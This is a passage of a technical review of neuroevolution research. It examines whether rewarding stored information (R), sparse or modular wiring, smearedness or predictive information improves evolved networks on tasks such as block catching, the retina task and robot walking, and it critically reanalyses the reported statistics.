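Kirkpatrick tested four other kinds of gate separately in Markov Brains, using 500 populations for each. Networks with arithmetic gates, neural gates or a mixture of the two did better with the bonus for at least 80% of the 10,000 generations. Networks with random gates did not, and they barely learned the task. Kirkpatrick's chart of their results only goes up to 38 correct decisions out of 64. Random gates can scramble a memory at any step, so it may be too unreliable for the motors to use even if the bonus preserves it.

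### The failure in fully connected networks

The bonus made no difference to fully connected recurrent neural networks, however many block games Kirkpatrick used for selection. In these networks, every node in one layer feeds every node in the next. Some outputs return as inputs at the following step, which gives the network its memory. Kirkpatrick evolved 200 populations per condition. The networks averaged less than 85% correct decisions at best, while Markov Brains reached about 90% or more. This direct test does not support other passages in the dissertation, where he writes as if the benefit in recurrent networks were established.

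Markov Brains with neural gates benefited from rewarding stored knowledge, even though they use the same weighted sums as the recurrent networks. The way individual nodes compute therefore can't explain why the recurrent networks didn't benefit. Unlike the recurrent networks, these Markov Brains are sparsely connected.

Kirkpatrick's explanation starts from this difference. A sparse network has to evolve every route that information travels along, so a bonus for stored information encourages something the network lacks. A fully connected network starts with all the routes and has to shut most of them. It may already hold more information than it can sort out, in which case a bonus for R rewards change in the wrong direction.

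Earlier findings partly support this. Hintze and colleagues found that Markov Brains concentrate what they store about each feature of the world in a few nodes, while recurrent networks spread it over all of them. A mutation to a recurrent network is therefore likely to disturb several memories at once. Marstaller and colleagues mention, without showing the data, that R stayed roughly constant in networks with fixed layers while their performance improved. A lack of stored information apparently did not limit the evolution of these networks.

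R can be unrelated to performance even in networks without full connectivity. Marstaller and colleagues also evolved neural networks whose wiring could change freely, like that of a Markov Brain. Across 200 final networks, the rank correlation between R and task performance was −0.10, which was not significant, compared with 0.55 for Markov Brains. Marstaller and colleagues suspect that neuron-like gates make it difficult to form memories, but Kirkpatrick's Markov Brains with neural gates still gained from the bonus.

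*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) reports that, in recurrent networks trained by gradient methods, the reward agents collected correlated with an estimate of how much information their memory held about the parts of the environment they couldn't see. The correlation was 0.82 in a maze that requires memory and between 0.53 and 0.60 in four other settings. Stored information can therefore accompany good performance in these networks, but the correlations don't show what effect rewarding it would have.

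Kirkpatrick's account is harder to judge because his charts for the recurrent networks show performance but not R, so it's unclear whether the bonus raised R without helping or failed to raise it at all. The networks also performed best when selection used only between an eighth and a quarter of the 64 block games, which suggests that something other than a shortage of stored knowledge limited their performance. Perhaps the populations got stuck when they had to satisfy all 64 games at once, and changing the selection of games prevented this.

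### Checks for hidden costs

Kirkpatrick tested the bonus in eight settings, because a method that speeds up evolution might produce networks that depend on the exact conditions in which they evolved. The settings combined four pairs of block sizes (catch 2 and avoid 4, 1 and 5, 3 and 5, 2 and 6) with two widths of the agent's blind spot. The bonus improved performance in all eight (p < 0.01 in each).

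He then tested the networks on block sizes they had not encountered while evolving. For example, networks that had evolved with sizes 2 and 4 now had to catch size 1 and avoid size 5. Networks that had evolved with the bonus did slightly but significantly better in three of the eight tests, and the other five showed no significant difference.

Kirkpatrick reads this as evidence that the bonus doesn't harm generalisation, and the results are consistent with that. But the networks with the bonus were better at the task they evolved for, so if they were no better with new block sizes, their advantage did not carry over in those five tests. Any extra knowledge the bonus produced was mostly specific to the original blocks.

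Sensor noise added only after evolution gave a similar result. Networks from the two conditions performed about equally well when each sensor had up to a 20% chance per step of showing a random bit. When the noise was present during evolution, however, the networks evolved with the bonus performed significantly better in tests without noise (p ≈ 0.00006, with 350 populations at each noise level).

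The benefit under noise surprised Kirkpatrick, because noisy sensors should also make R less accurate. He suggests that R gives selection a second source of information when the task score becomes unreliable, or that the bonus favours agents that explore more.

Another possible reason is that R counts only what the memory adds to the current sensor readings, and noisy readings leave more to add. Suppose a sensor shows the block's direction and a hidden node holds an earlier reading of it. Without noise, the node adds nothing, so R is zero. If each reading is independently wrong 10% of the time, as it would be at the highest noise level, the earlier reading adds about 0.21 bits. Under noise, the bonus therefore rewards networks for combining several readings, which is what they need to do.

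The bonus also helps without noise, so the experiment doesn't establish that it is especially helpful under noise. Showing that would require a larger gain at higher noise levels, and Kirkpatrick reports only a single comparison of the two conditions.

### Fewer test games

Calculating R takes time. Kirkpatrick reduced the work by proving that R requires only four entropies:

R = H(S,E) + H(S,M) − H(S) − H(E,M,S),

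where S, E and M are again the states of the sensors, the environment and the memory. Even so, evolution with the bonus took longer than evolution without it whenever both used the same number of block games. The extra time pays off only if the bonus saves work elsewhere.

Kirkpatrick looked for such a saving by basing selection on fewer games. Each generation played a new random set of the 64 games, and he calculated both the task score and R from those games alone. He tried 12 set sizes from 1 to 64, with 200 populations for each size and condition, and tested the final Markov Brains on all 64 games.

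| | 16 games, with the bonus | 32 games, without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on all 64 games | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Average running time | about 1,800 seconds | about 2,370 seconds |

With the bonus, evolution reached nearly the same performance in half as many games and about 24% less computing time. The time saving is based on the roughly two-thirds of runs with recorded times. Kirkpatrick chose this pair from 12 set sizes after seeing the results, so the typical saving may be smaller.

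R is useful here because it is less affected than the task score by the small sample of games. Suppose one network is better than another in exactly four of the 64 games. If the program draws only 16 games, it misses all four in 31% of generations, and the two networks then get the same task score. With 32 games, this happens in only 6% of generations. R is less affected because the program records the memory at every step, so 16 games provide 16 decisions but 512 moments at which to compare the memory with the world.

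Part of the gain may arise simply because smaller sets of games weaken selection for the task relative to the bonus. Among all 64 games, four more correct decisions multiply a network's fitness by 2.14. Among 16 games, the same network gets only one more right on average, which multiplies its fitness by 1.21, while the bonus can still double fitness. Kirkpatrick could have compensated by giving each decision more weight in the small sets. Comparing the results with populations evolved that way would show how much of the saving depends on R.

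The sets changed in every generation, so a lineage encountered all 64 games many times in 10,000 generations. In a further experiment, Kirkpatrick permanently withheld 16 of the games to test the networks on unfamiliar ones. When he chose these at random, networks that had evolved with the bonus did better on them, especially if selection used fewer than 20 games. They also did better, often by 5 percentage points or more, when he withheld four neighbouring starting positions. When he withheld four evenly spaced starting positions, the bonus made no notable difference.

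In the hardest version, he withheld every game with one combination of size and direction, such as large blocks moving left. With or without the bonus, the networks then got fewer than 40% of the withheld games right. The networks probably evolved a shortcut. If large blocks never move left, a network can safely catch every block that moves left, but this rule fails in every withheld game. The bonus rewards a network for storing the block's size and direction but not for combining them correctly, so it does not protect against such a rule.

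### Two small tasks and one research group

The evidence for R-augmentation is strong enough to make chance an implausible explanation for the results in sparse networks. Kirkpatrick repeated the basic comparison with hundreds of populations at a time, in eight versions of the block game and with several types of gate, and the bonus usually helped. The effect persisted when he reprogrammed the calculation of R and dropped one of the world's four original features.

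It's much less certain how far the results extend. They come from two tasks, a block game with four sensors and a comparison of two small numbers, in which the experimenter can list in advance the few facts a good network needs to remember. Real problems rarely come with such a list, and in the number task the list includes the answer. Kirkpatrick argues that the saving in test cases would be larger in computationally demanding tasks, such as physics simulations, where the time to calculate R would matter less. That is true if R stays quick to calculate, but larger tasks usually need larger memories, which make R harder to estimate.

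The experiments also come from a small group of researchers around Hintze and Adami at Michigan State University. Kirkpatrick ran his on a single software platform, MABE, so an error in shared code could affect many of the results. An independent group using its own code and choice of task would test the results better than evolving more populations on the block-catching task.

No such replication appears to have been published by late 2026, and newer work on information in recurrent networks has other aims. *Quantifying and maximizing the information flux in recurrent neural networks* (2023) describes evolving networks of five neurons to maximise the mutual information between their successive states. This information rose steadily, but it concerns only the network's own states, so the experiment does not test whether knowledge of an outside world helps with a task.

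Kirkpatrick hopes that developers of conventional neural networks will add R to the error that training reduces. He concedes that this is difficult because gradient training works very differently from evolution. Gradient training requires a measure of how a small change in each connection would affect R, which a count of on/off states doesn't provide. According to *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), researchers have typically dealt with this problem by using either specialised models with manageable formulas or evolution.

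The 2025 work also minimises the mutual information between groups of neurons in a recurrent network so that the groups come to do different jobs, whereas most earlier studies maximised information measures. If Kirkpatrick is right that fully connected networks start with too much information flow, rewarding them for separating their parts may work better than rewarding them for storing more information.

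## Rewarding sparse and modular wiring

A researcher who rewards wiring must guess which wiring suits the task, but does not need the list of facts worth knowing that a bonus for stored knowledge requires. Experiments have rewarded sparse wiring, modular wiring, a particular layout or a variety of layouts, and the results depend heavily on which one they reward.

### A task with two halves

Many of these experiments use the retina task, which comes from Kashtan and Alon's 2005 work. A network receives eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Each half can show 16 patterns, eight of which count as an object. The network should output yes only if both halves contain an object. This is true of 8 × 8 = 64 of the 256 possible images, so a network that always outputs no is right 75% of the time.

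The task splits into parts because a network can judge each half separately and then combine the two yes-or-no answers. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used networks with up to eight, four and two nodes in three hidden layers, with connections only from one layer to the next. Connecting every node to every node in the next layer takes 106 connections, while dividing the same nodes into left and right halves that meet only at the output takes 54. A connection cost, which penalises the number or length of connections, therefore favours the divided network when both perform equally well. The cost does not measure modularity, but modules appear because the task can be solved without connections between the halves.

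Modules can help evolution because a mutation in the left half cannot disturb what the right half already does. They also make it easier to adapt to a related task. Suppose one node outputs +1 if there is an object on the left and −1 if not, and another does the same for the right. The output node adds the two values and a threshold of −1, and the network outputs yes if the total is zero or more. Two objects give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the output is yes, and a single object gives −1, so the output is no. If a mutation raises the threshold to 0, a single object gives 0, and the network now outputs yes if there is an object on either side. In a network that mixes the two halves, the same change in behaviour may require many mutations.

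### Selecting for cheap wiring

Clune and colleagues evolved 50 populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, using Pareto selection for high task performance and low connection cost. They evolved another 50 populations for performance alone. The connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, calculated after the program moved the hidden nodes to the positions that minimized this sum.

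The program considered connection cost in only 25% of comparisons between networks and compared performance alone in the rest. This makes networks with very few connections, which have a low connection cost but are useless, less likely to survive. Ordinary Pareto selection would protect them, but here a better performer beats them whenever the comparison ignores cost. The results were similar for other percentages, including 100%.

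| | Performance and connection cost | Performance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of correct answers | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Median modularity (Q) | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 56% of runs | never |
| Two nodes that judge the halves perfectly | 39% of runs | never |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 3 | 65 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 12 | 222.5 |

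The difference in median performance is small, since a score of 0.98 means about five wrong answers out of 256. The difference in reliability is larger. Clune and colleagues needed 110 runs with the connection cost, and 320 without it, to collect 50 perfect networks for the adaptation tests.

They then moved the perfect networks to the other version of the task. A network that answers "both sides" perfectly gets only half of the images right when the question becomes "either side", because the correct answer changes for the 128 images with exactly one object. The median of three generations fits the threshold example above. At their mutation rate, about 20 of 1,000 copies in each generation would have the necessary change in the output node's threshold.

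The adaptation test doesn't isolate the effect of modules, however. The connection cost still applied after the task changed, and the networks that had evolved with it also had fewer nodes and connections. Either could have contributed to the faster adaptation.

Other controls strengthen the main result. A second objective might help only by keeping the population varied, so Clune and colleagues replaced the connection cost with a random number for each network. Performance and modularity were both significantly lower than with the cost. They also made mutations that remove connections up to ten times as likely as mutations that add them, but the networks became neither sparser nor more modular. The cost worked about as well when it counted connections instead of measuring their length, and when the input positions were shuffled so that the pixels of each half were no longer next to each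 other.

To find out why penalising connection cost improved performance, Clune and colleagues used a separate search to map the best networks at each combination of connection cost and modularity. Perfect networks existed at many levels of modularity, so the task does not require modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular, and the penalty pushed populations towards them. Without it, many populations stayed among non-modular networks with high connection costs, in areas where the search found no perfect solutions. Clune and colleagues add that smaller networks have fewer parameters to get right.

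In another task, the network had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which does not split into separate parts. The connection cost still raised modularity, though by less than on the retina task. Modules in an evolved network are therefore not proof that its task has separate parts.

Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* that a connection cost can also produce hierarchy, in which modules are made of smaller modules. Networks evolved without the cost did not become hierarchical, even when the task was, and they performed worse and adapted more slowly than networks evolved with it. Hierarchy improved adaptability even after the researchers accounted for modularity.

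Cheap wiring is not a generally safe target, since rewarding sparseness lowered average performance in the later account of the block-catching experiment.

### One layout, modularity in general, or variety

A connection cost rewards modules only indirectly. Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen (2019), in *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*, compared three ways of rewarding them directly, each as a second objective in Pareto selection:

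- a match with a layout that the researcher specifies
- high modularity (Q), whatever the layout
- a layout that differs from those of the other networks in the population

A fourth group of populations evolved for task performance alone. There were 50 runs of each kind on each task.

To compare two layouts, the program first finds the grouping of nodes that gives a network the highest Q. It then calculates two scores for the inputs or outputs of interest. Uniformity is the share of nodes that stay with the main part of their recommended group. The conflict score is the share of node pairs from different recommended groups that are also in different groups in the network. The distance between the layouts is 1 minus the average of the two scores.

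On the retina task, the recommended layout has the four left inputs in one group and the four right inputs in another. If a network puts all eight in one group, its uniformity is 1 but its conflict score is 0, so the distance is 0.5. If it puts three left inputs in one group and the other five inputs in a second, its uniformity is 7/8. This grouping separates 12 of the 16 possible left-right pairs, so the conflict score is 3/4 and the distance is about 0.19. Selection can therefore reward partial progress towards the recommended layout.

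Ellefsen and colleagues also made a non-modular version of the retina task by choosing 64 of the 256 images at random to require a yes. They kept the recommendation to separate left from right, although no division of the pixels helps with this task. In the third task, a network had to make a simulated robot with six legs and three joint movements per leg walk as far as possible in 400 time steps. The recommended layout put the 18 outputs into three groups, one for each kind of joint movement.

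| Objective added to task performance | Retina task | Non-modular retina task | Six-legged walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified layout | One of the two fastest to reach a perfect score; 92% of final networks matched the layout | Worse than performance alone | Similar to general modularity; 42% matched the layout |
| General modularity | Slower to reach a perfect score; 22% matched | Worse than performance alone | Similar to the specified layout; none matched |
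| Variety of layouts | One of the two fastest to reach a perfect score | Better than performance alone | Significantly better than all the others |

The retina task is the best case for specifying a layout, because the right one is obvious from the task description. When networks were rewarded for matching that layout, the average network matched it completely within a few hundred generations. Rewarding modularity in general helped less, although it produced the networks with the highest Q. Many layouts have a high Q, and most of them do not separate left from right. The modularity objective worked better when Ellefsen and colleagues applied it only 25% of the time, but networks rewarded for the specified layout or for variety still reached perfect scores sooner.

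In the walking task, specifying the layout gave about 42% of the networks exactly the recommended groups. None of the networks selected for general modularity had those groups, but they walked about as well. Ellefsen and colleagues acknowledge that another recommendation might have worked better. Grouping the joints by leg would have been just as natural. But a researcher who has to test several layouts to find a useful one loses much of the advantage of specifying it.

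The non-modular retina task is a stricter test because the recommended wiring is certainly wrong for it. Rewarding either the specified layout or general modularity lowered performance. Pareto selection did not prevent this, because networks that match the layout but perform badly also take up places in the population.

Rewarding variety avoids a fixed guess about which layout is useful, because the reward for a layout depends on how many other networks share it. Suppose a population of 100 contains two layouts that are 0.5 apart, one in 90 networks and the other in 10. A network's average distance to the population is 0.05 if it has the common layout and 0.45 if it has the rare one. If the rare layout spreads to half of the population, both averages become 0.25 and its advantage disappears. A useless layout can gain from being rare, but the reward alone cannot spread it through the whole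 population. A useful layout can keep spreading because it also improves performance.

Rewarding a specified layout thus depends on the researcher knowing how to divide the task, and rewarding general modularity depends on the task having parts. Rewarding variety requires only that some differences in layout affect how well networks can do the task, which explains why it helped more widely. It still depends on a good definition of difference. Ellefsen and colleagues note that Mouret and Doncieux had earlier tried rewarding differences in the exact pattern of connections, which did not improve the search. They attribute their own success to comparing groups of nodes, which are more likely to reflect how a network divides up a problem.

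They also compared rewarding networks for having varied layouts with rewarding them for varied behaviour, meaning outputs that differ from those of the rest of the population. Rewarding varied layouts led to the best solutions significantly faster on the retina task, and the two methods performed about equally well on the walking task. Behaviour is harder to compare across tasks because the researcher has to decide which outputs to record and under which conditions. For the robot, this required a list of 540 yes-or-no values per network.

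### Does more modularity mean better performance?

Some algorithms produce modular networks without a reward for modularity. Munn and Gallagher (2022), in *Modularity in NEAT Reinforcement Learning Networks*, studied NEAT, an algorithm that evolves both the layout and the strength of a network's connections. They tested it on three standard control problems: making a two-legged robot walk, landing a spacecraft and swinging up a two-part pendulum. Modularity rose in all three, although selection depended only on task performance. In the walking and pendulum problems, modularity kept rising after performance had levelled off. Munn and Gallagher suspect that NEAT is biased towards modular networks.

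They then added a bonus for Q in the walking problem. The bonus grew with both Q and the task score, up to a limit of between 10% and 20% of that score. With a 20% limit, a network with a Q of 0.5 received a bonus of about 10% of its task score. Larger bonuses produced more modular networks, so selection was responding to the reward. But none of the five bonus sizes significantly improved task performance.

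Two of the five bonus sizes had higher average performance than no bonus, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The text gives 20 runs per bonus size, while a caption gives ten. The experiment was also a weak test of whether modularity helps, because the networks became modular even without the bonus.

The argument that direct rewards are unlikely to help rests mainly on another experiment, in which Munn and Gallagher used MAP-Elites to sort walking networks by two traits. One was Q. The other measured how unevenly a network used the robot's four joints:

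D = (largest total torque − smallest total torque) / largest total torque.

If the busiest joint does five times as much work as the least busy one, D is 0.8. The best networks had a Q between 0.25 and 0.5 and a D between 0.55 and 0.7. Networks with a D above 0.8 produced poor walking at any level of modularity. The best network scored 254 and ordinary NEAT about 248, both below the 300 that counts as solving the problem.

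Munn and Gallagher conclude that the best level of modularity depends on other properties of the network, and that optimising modularity directly is therefore "unlikely to help". The grid supports the narrower claim that more modularity isn't always better. A bonus for reaching an intermediate Q might still work, but the researcher would have to know the right value. The best range differed between the grid and the NEAT runs, even though both used the same task and network encoding.

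Connection costs often improve performance. Munn and Gallagher suggest that the benefit may come from having fewer connections, since a connection cost does not reward only modularity. Clune and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation, because their connection cost produced networks that were both smaller and more modular.

A later experiment with gradient training suggests that having fewer connections cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, placed 131 recurrent nodes around a circle and penalised connections according to their strength and length. The program removed and regrew connections during training but kept their total number constant, and the penalty still improved accuracy on several recognition tasks. As the penalty increased, accuracy rose, levelled off and then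 fell. Modularity peaked near the penalties that gave the best accuracy, then declined.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes a similar limit in reinforcement learning. A connection cost produced separate modules for horizontal and vertical navigation. Increasing the cost after the modules had formed made the networks rely increasingly on information about the goal, until both their sparsity and the reward they collected collapsed.

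### Which penalties produce modules

Gradient training usually applies a connection cost by penalising the strengths of connections, called weights. An L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. Under L2, the pull towards zero weakens as a weight shrinks, so many weak connections survive. Under L1, the pull stays constant until the weight reaches zero, which removes the connection.

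Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained networks on five calculations at once, including a + b and a × b. They measured how far each important connection served one calculation rather than several. In the last hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 with a weak L1 penalty and 0.88 with an L1 penalty five times as strong. Doubling the stronger penalty left the score at 0.87. An L2 penalty produced less specialised connections. The first hidden layer remained largely shared, which makes sense because all five calculations use the same two input numbers.

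In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) explain mathematically why an L2 penalty does not favour modules. The penalty is no larger when a network mixes unrelated signals, as long as later connections separate them again. Their networks had to learn four independent functions, each with its own input and output. Adding random noise of a constant size to the nodes, which has the same effect as an L2 penalty, left the signals mixed. When the noise grew with a node's activity, the networks formed four separate groups. Stronger noise made small networks more modular but less accurate.

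Lowering connection cost does not always make networks more modular. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, Dehghani (2026) evolved recurrent networks to forecast a chaotic system, selecting only for accurate predictions. The average connection cost fell from about 68 to 29, but average modularity (Q) stayed within 0.002 of zero. Dehghani interprets the constant Q as a sign that selection kept modularity at a suitable level. A simpler explanation is that the genome contained only five general settings, such as the number of nodes and of connections per node, and the program drew the individual connections at random. Selection could therefore make the networks sparser, but it could not remove specific connections between groups of nodes.

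### Separate wiring and separate jobs

Even a network with clearly separate groups of nodes may not divide the work between them. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two modules of 25 nodes. Each module saw a different handwritten digit, and to solve the task they needed to exchange only one bit, whether a digit was odd or even. If p is the share of possible connections between the modules that exist, then

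Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

A Q of 0.4 is high for two modules, where the maximum is 0.5, but it still corresponds to a p of 11%, or about 69 connections in each direction, which can carry far more than one bit. Béna and Goodman found only weak specialisation at this level, with a sharp rise only when Q was close to its maximum. Specialisation also required digits that varied independently of each other, and it was strongest when the modules had few nodes or few connections between them. A bonus for Q could therefore produce modular wiring without the specialisation that the bonus was meant to encourage.

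One alternative is to reward how a network uses its modules. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, did this in networks that sort images into 100 classes. They divided one layer into four modules and let only the most active one respond to each image. An extra training term rewarded the network for choosing a module clearly and for using all four equally often. They compared this with an existing method that rewards the clustering of weights within modules.

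| Training method | Accuracy | Information that the most active module gives about the class |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for modules | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| Reward for clustered weights | 57.7% | 0.049 |
| Reward for competitive use | 57.8% | 0.649 |

With four modules, the information can be at most about 1.39 in the same units. Clustering the weights barely raised the information, while rewarding competitive use raised it to almost half of that maximum, at about the same accuracy.

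The contrast is less clear when modules are switched off. If a module specialises in certain classes, removing it should harm performance on those classes more than on others. In the layer used for the table, the difference was 11.0 percentage points with competitive use, 21.9 with clustered weights and 10.6 without any reward for modules. In the next layer, it was 18.2 points with competitive use, 13.9 with clustered weights and 6.8 without a reward. But with clustered weights a few modules handled most of the classes, while competitive use spread the classes evenly. The removal test is better evidence of specialisation than the table, because Rossigneux and Haroun trained their networks to make the choice of module informative about the image, which is close to what the table measures.

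## Internal bonuses that lower task performance

Rewarding an unsuitable layout of memories can lower task performance, just as rewarding an unsuitable layout of connections can. In a 2021 paper that is also a chapter of Kirkpatrick's dissertation, Kirkpatrick and Hintze rewarded Markov Brains for smearedness, which is high when many nodes hold information about the same feature of the world. Both maximizing and minimizing smearedness lowered task performance.

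### Memories spread too widely or not enough

Earlier work had suggested that less smeared memories would be better. Hintze and colleagues had compared three kinds of network that caught blocks perfectly: Markov Brains, fully connected recurrent networks, and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks with an extra memory channel. They replaced some of the sensor readings with random bits and tested each network 20 times at each noise level. Markov Brains had the least smeared memories and performed best under noise, followed on both measures by LSTMs and then fully connected recurrent networks. They took this as a sign that smeared memories make networks vulnerable to noise. But their trend line runs through only three averages, and the three kinds of network also differ in other ways, such as the density of their connections.

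Kirkpatrick tested smearedness as a bonus in the block game and in the number-comparison task. He ran 100 populations for 20,000 generations in each condition. If S is the smearedness and S_max its maximum, he multiplied the task score 1.1^(C − I) by one of these factors:

- 1 + S/S_max, to reward high smearedness
- 2 − S/S_max, to reward low smearedness
- 2 − |S − T| / max(T, S_max − T), to reward closeness to a target T

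All three factors lie between 1 and 2, like the bonus for R.

On both tasks, populations rewarded for high or low smearedness performed worse than populations without a bonus. Kirkpatrick did not trace the cause, but the formulas suggest an explanation. A network that stores nothing has a smearedness of zero, so it gets the full bonus for low smearedness. If S_max is 18, the top of the range in his later experiments, such a network has a 20% advantage over one with a smearedness of 6, which is almost as much as it would gain from one more correct decision. When high smearedness is rewarded, a Markov Brain with eight hidden nodes can earn a large bonus by copying the block's direction into all of them, which leaves no node for the block's size.

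Kirkpatrick then tried targets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. In the block game, populations with targets of 4, 6 and 10 ended above those without a bonus, and targets could beat the bonus for R. In number comparison, a target of 6 seems to have helped only for a while. Those populations were ahead at around 3,000 generations but level at the end. No target beat the bonus for R on that task.

The block-game results don't point to a single best value. If performance peaked near 6 and fell on either side, a target of 8 should have worked better than 10, but 10 helped and 8 did not. Chance may account for some of this, since the gains were small and Kirkpatrick reports no significance tests for them. Networks without a bonus already got 97.4% of decisions right, so no bonus could add more than about 1.7 correct decisions out of 64. To look for this small gain, he had to run 500 more populations per task,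 which meant testing a billion networks. He calls the approach "extremely wasteful" and concludes that a target is practical only if the researcher knows the right value beforehand.

### Mapping R and smearedness

MAP-Elites sorts networks into cells by chosen traits and keeps the best performer in each cell, so it can examine many values of those traits at once. Kirkpatrick's grid had ten ranges of R, from 0 to 2 bits, and 20 ranges of smearedness, from 0 to 18, plus cells for values outside these ranges. Each run began with 100 random networks and then tested ten mutated copies in each of 200,000 rounds, for a total of about two million tests, the same number as in 20,000 generations of 100 networks. Kirkpatrick did 100 runs on each task and averaged the task performance in each cell across the runs.

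The best networks had intermediate smearedness, as he expected. They also had intermediate R, which surprised him because the bonus always increases with R.

| | Block catching | Number comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 97.41% | 97.39% |
| Bonus for R | about 98.4% | about 97.9% |
| MAP-Elites, best cell | 99.66% | 86.66% |

In the block game, MAP-Elites also did significantly better than the bonus for R (p < 0.0001), but in number comparison it did far worse than ordinary evolution. Kirkpatrick suspects his grid was too large for this task, because the networks never reached cells with smearedness above about 10. He thinks this weakened selection.

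The comparison in the block game is biased in favour of MAP-Elites. Kirkpatrick picked the best of more than 200 cells after seeing the results, whereas ordinary evolution had only one average. If all 200 cells were equally good and each cell's result had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs, an average over 100 runs would have a standard error of 0.3 points. The highest of 200 independent averages would then be about 0.8 points above the true value by chance. If only ten runs had filled each cell, the excess would be about 2.6 points. Neighbouring cells probably have similar results, which would make the real excess smaller.

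MAP-Elites also keeps each cell's best network until it finds a better one. In ordinary evolution, every copy of a perfect network carries new mutations, and the population may lose the perfect version before the last generation. Kirkpatrick measured ordinary evolution by the networks in its last generation, not by the best network it ever produced.

Luck in the tests can add to the advantage. Some of Kirkpatrick's gates acted at random, so a network could score differently each time he tested it. A network that happens to do well once can take over a cell and keep it. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that simulated robots stored after only one trial each performed worse than their recorded scores when the researchers ran them again. In *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020), a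 collection built with one test per controller contained 2,937 solutions, while one built with five tests per controller contained only 1,957. The collections shrank noticeably when the researchers retested every solution.

Averaging the same cell across all runs can also understate how well MAP-Elites performs, so the 86.66% may be too low. If one run finds its best network at an R of 0.7 and another at 1.3, no single cell contains both, and the average in each cell is lower than the average of the two best networks. A fairer comparison would take the best network from each MAP-Elites run and the best network produced at any point in each ordinary run, and give both a new set of tests.

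The map doesn't prove that a high R harms performance either. Few networks reach a high R, so the cells at that end of the grid receive fewer candidates, and the best of 100 candidates is usually worse than the best of 10,000. Cells in the middle could therefore hold better networks even if R had no effect on performance. Counting the candidates each cell received would help separate these explanations.

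Even if an intermediate level of R is best for the task, a bonus for more R can help. Populations start with little R, so the bonus moves them towards the middle of the range, and selection for the task limits how far they go beyond it. The bonus becomes harmful only if it keeps raising R after further increases stop helping the task.

### Faster learning with a lower final level

A bonus can also help at first and do harm later. *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward* (Zahedi, Martius and Ay, 2013) tested this with sensor-to-sensor predictive information, which is high when the sensor readings vary a lot but each one predicts the next. Schossau and colleagues also rewarded this measure, and it lowered block-catching performance.

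An agent with high predictive information therefore moves in varied but regular ways. Zahedi and colleagues hoped such an agent would discover regularities it could use for a task.

Zahedi and colleagues used a policy-gradient method rather than evolution. Their program keeps a single set of connection strengths, so there is no population from which useful mutations can disappear. At each step, it draws a random change, tests the network once with the change added and once with it subtracted, and moves the connection strengths towards the better version. But like evolution, it compares networks by their total reward over a whole episode, including the bonus. They added the bonus to the task reward and expressed its weight as a percentage of the highest possible task reward.

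In the first of three experiments, a network had to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it. It earned points only while the pole was within five degrees of upright, and more points the closer the cart was to the centre. The task conflicts with the bonus, because a balanced pole hardly moves, so the sensor readings hardly vary. Zahedi and colleagues ran each condition 100 times for 10,000 batches, where a batch is one update of the connection strengths. In the fully connected network, which they discuss in detail, every bonus sped up learning during the first 4,000 batches. At about that point, networks without a bonus overtook those with a 5% bonus. By about 5,000 batches, they had also caught up with those with 2.5% and 3.75% bonuses, and only the 1.25% bonus still gave an advantage. None of these differences was significant.

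The weight matters because a constant bonus can change which behaviour earns the most. In this task, a network could earn at most 4,000 points in 2,000 steps, so a 5% bonus was worth up to 200 points. Suppose a network could get half of that bonus by letting the pole swing, but would lose 80 task points by doing so. With the 5% bonus, it would gain 100 points and lose 80, so swinging would score higher than steady balancing. With a 1.25% bonus, it would gain only 25 points, and steady balancing would still score higher.

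In the second experiment, a six-legged robot had to walk as far as possible on flat ground. Its controller was already suited to walking, and every small improvement earned more reward. The bonus made no noticeable difference.

The third task was much harder. Another six-legged robot started inside a walled arena and received no reward until it got out. After that, its reward was its distance from the arena. Its network had 156 adjustable values and no built-in walking pattern. Zahedi and colleagues ran each condition 30 times and measured the average number of batches the robot needed to get five metres beyond the walls.

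| Height of the walls | Batches with a 1% bonus | Batches without a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No walls | 250 | 500 |
| 10 cm | 350 | 1,100 |
| 20 cm | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |

The bonus helped more as the task got harder. While the robot is trapped, random changes to the network rarely affect the task reward, so only the bonus favours one movement over another. But after longer training (up to 35,000 batches with the highest walls), the robots with a bonus performed the same as or worse than the others. Once a robot can escape, it gets more reward by walking fast, and the most varied leg movements are probably not the fastest.

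Zahedi and colleagues also tried rewarding varied sensor readings alone, without requiring them to be predictable. This worked at least as well as the full bonus in every experiment. The early gain therefore probably came from making the agents move around until they found the task reward, and had little to do with the regularities that motivated the measure.

They generally advise against this kind of bonus, but recommend a weight of around 1% when fast early learning matters most. They also suggest multiplying the bonus instead of adding it, as Schossau and colleagues later did. Their results don't carry over directly to evolution, but they mention a 2006 evolutionary experiment in which Prokopenko and colleagues included predictive information in the fitness of a snake-like robot. The robot moved more robustly than when fitness counted only distance.

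### Complex networks that ignored food

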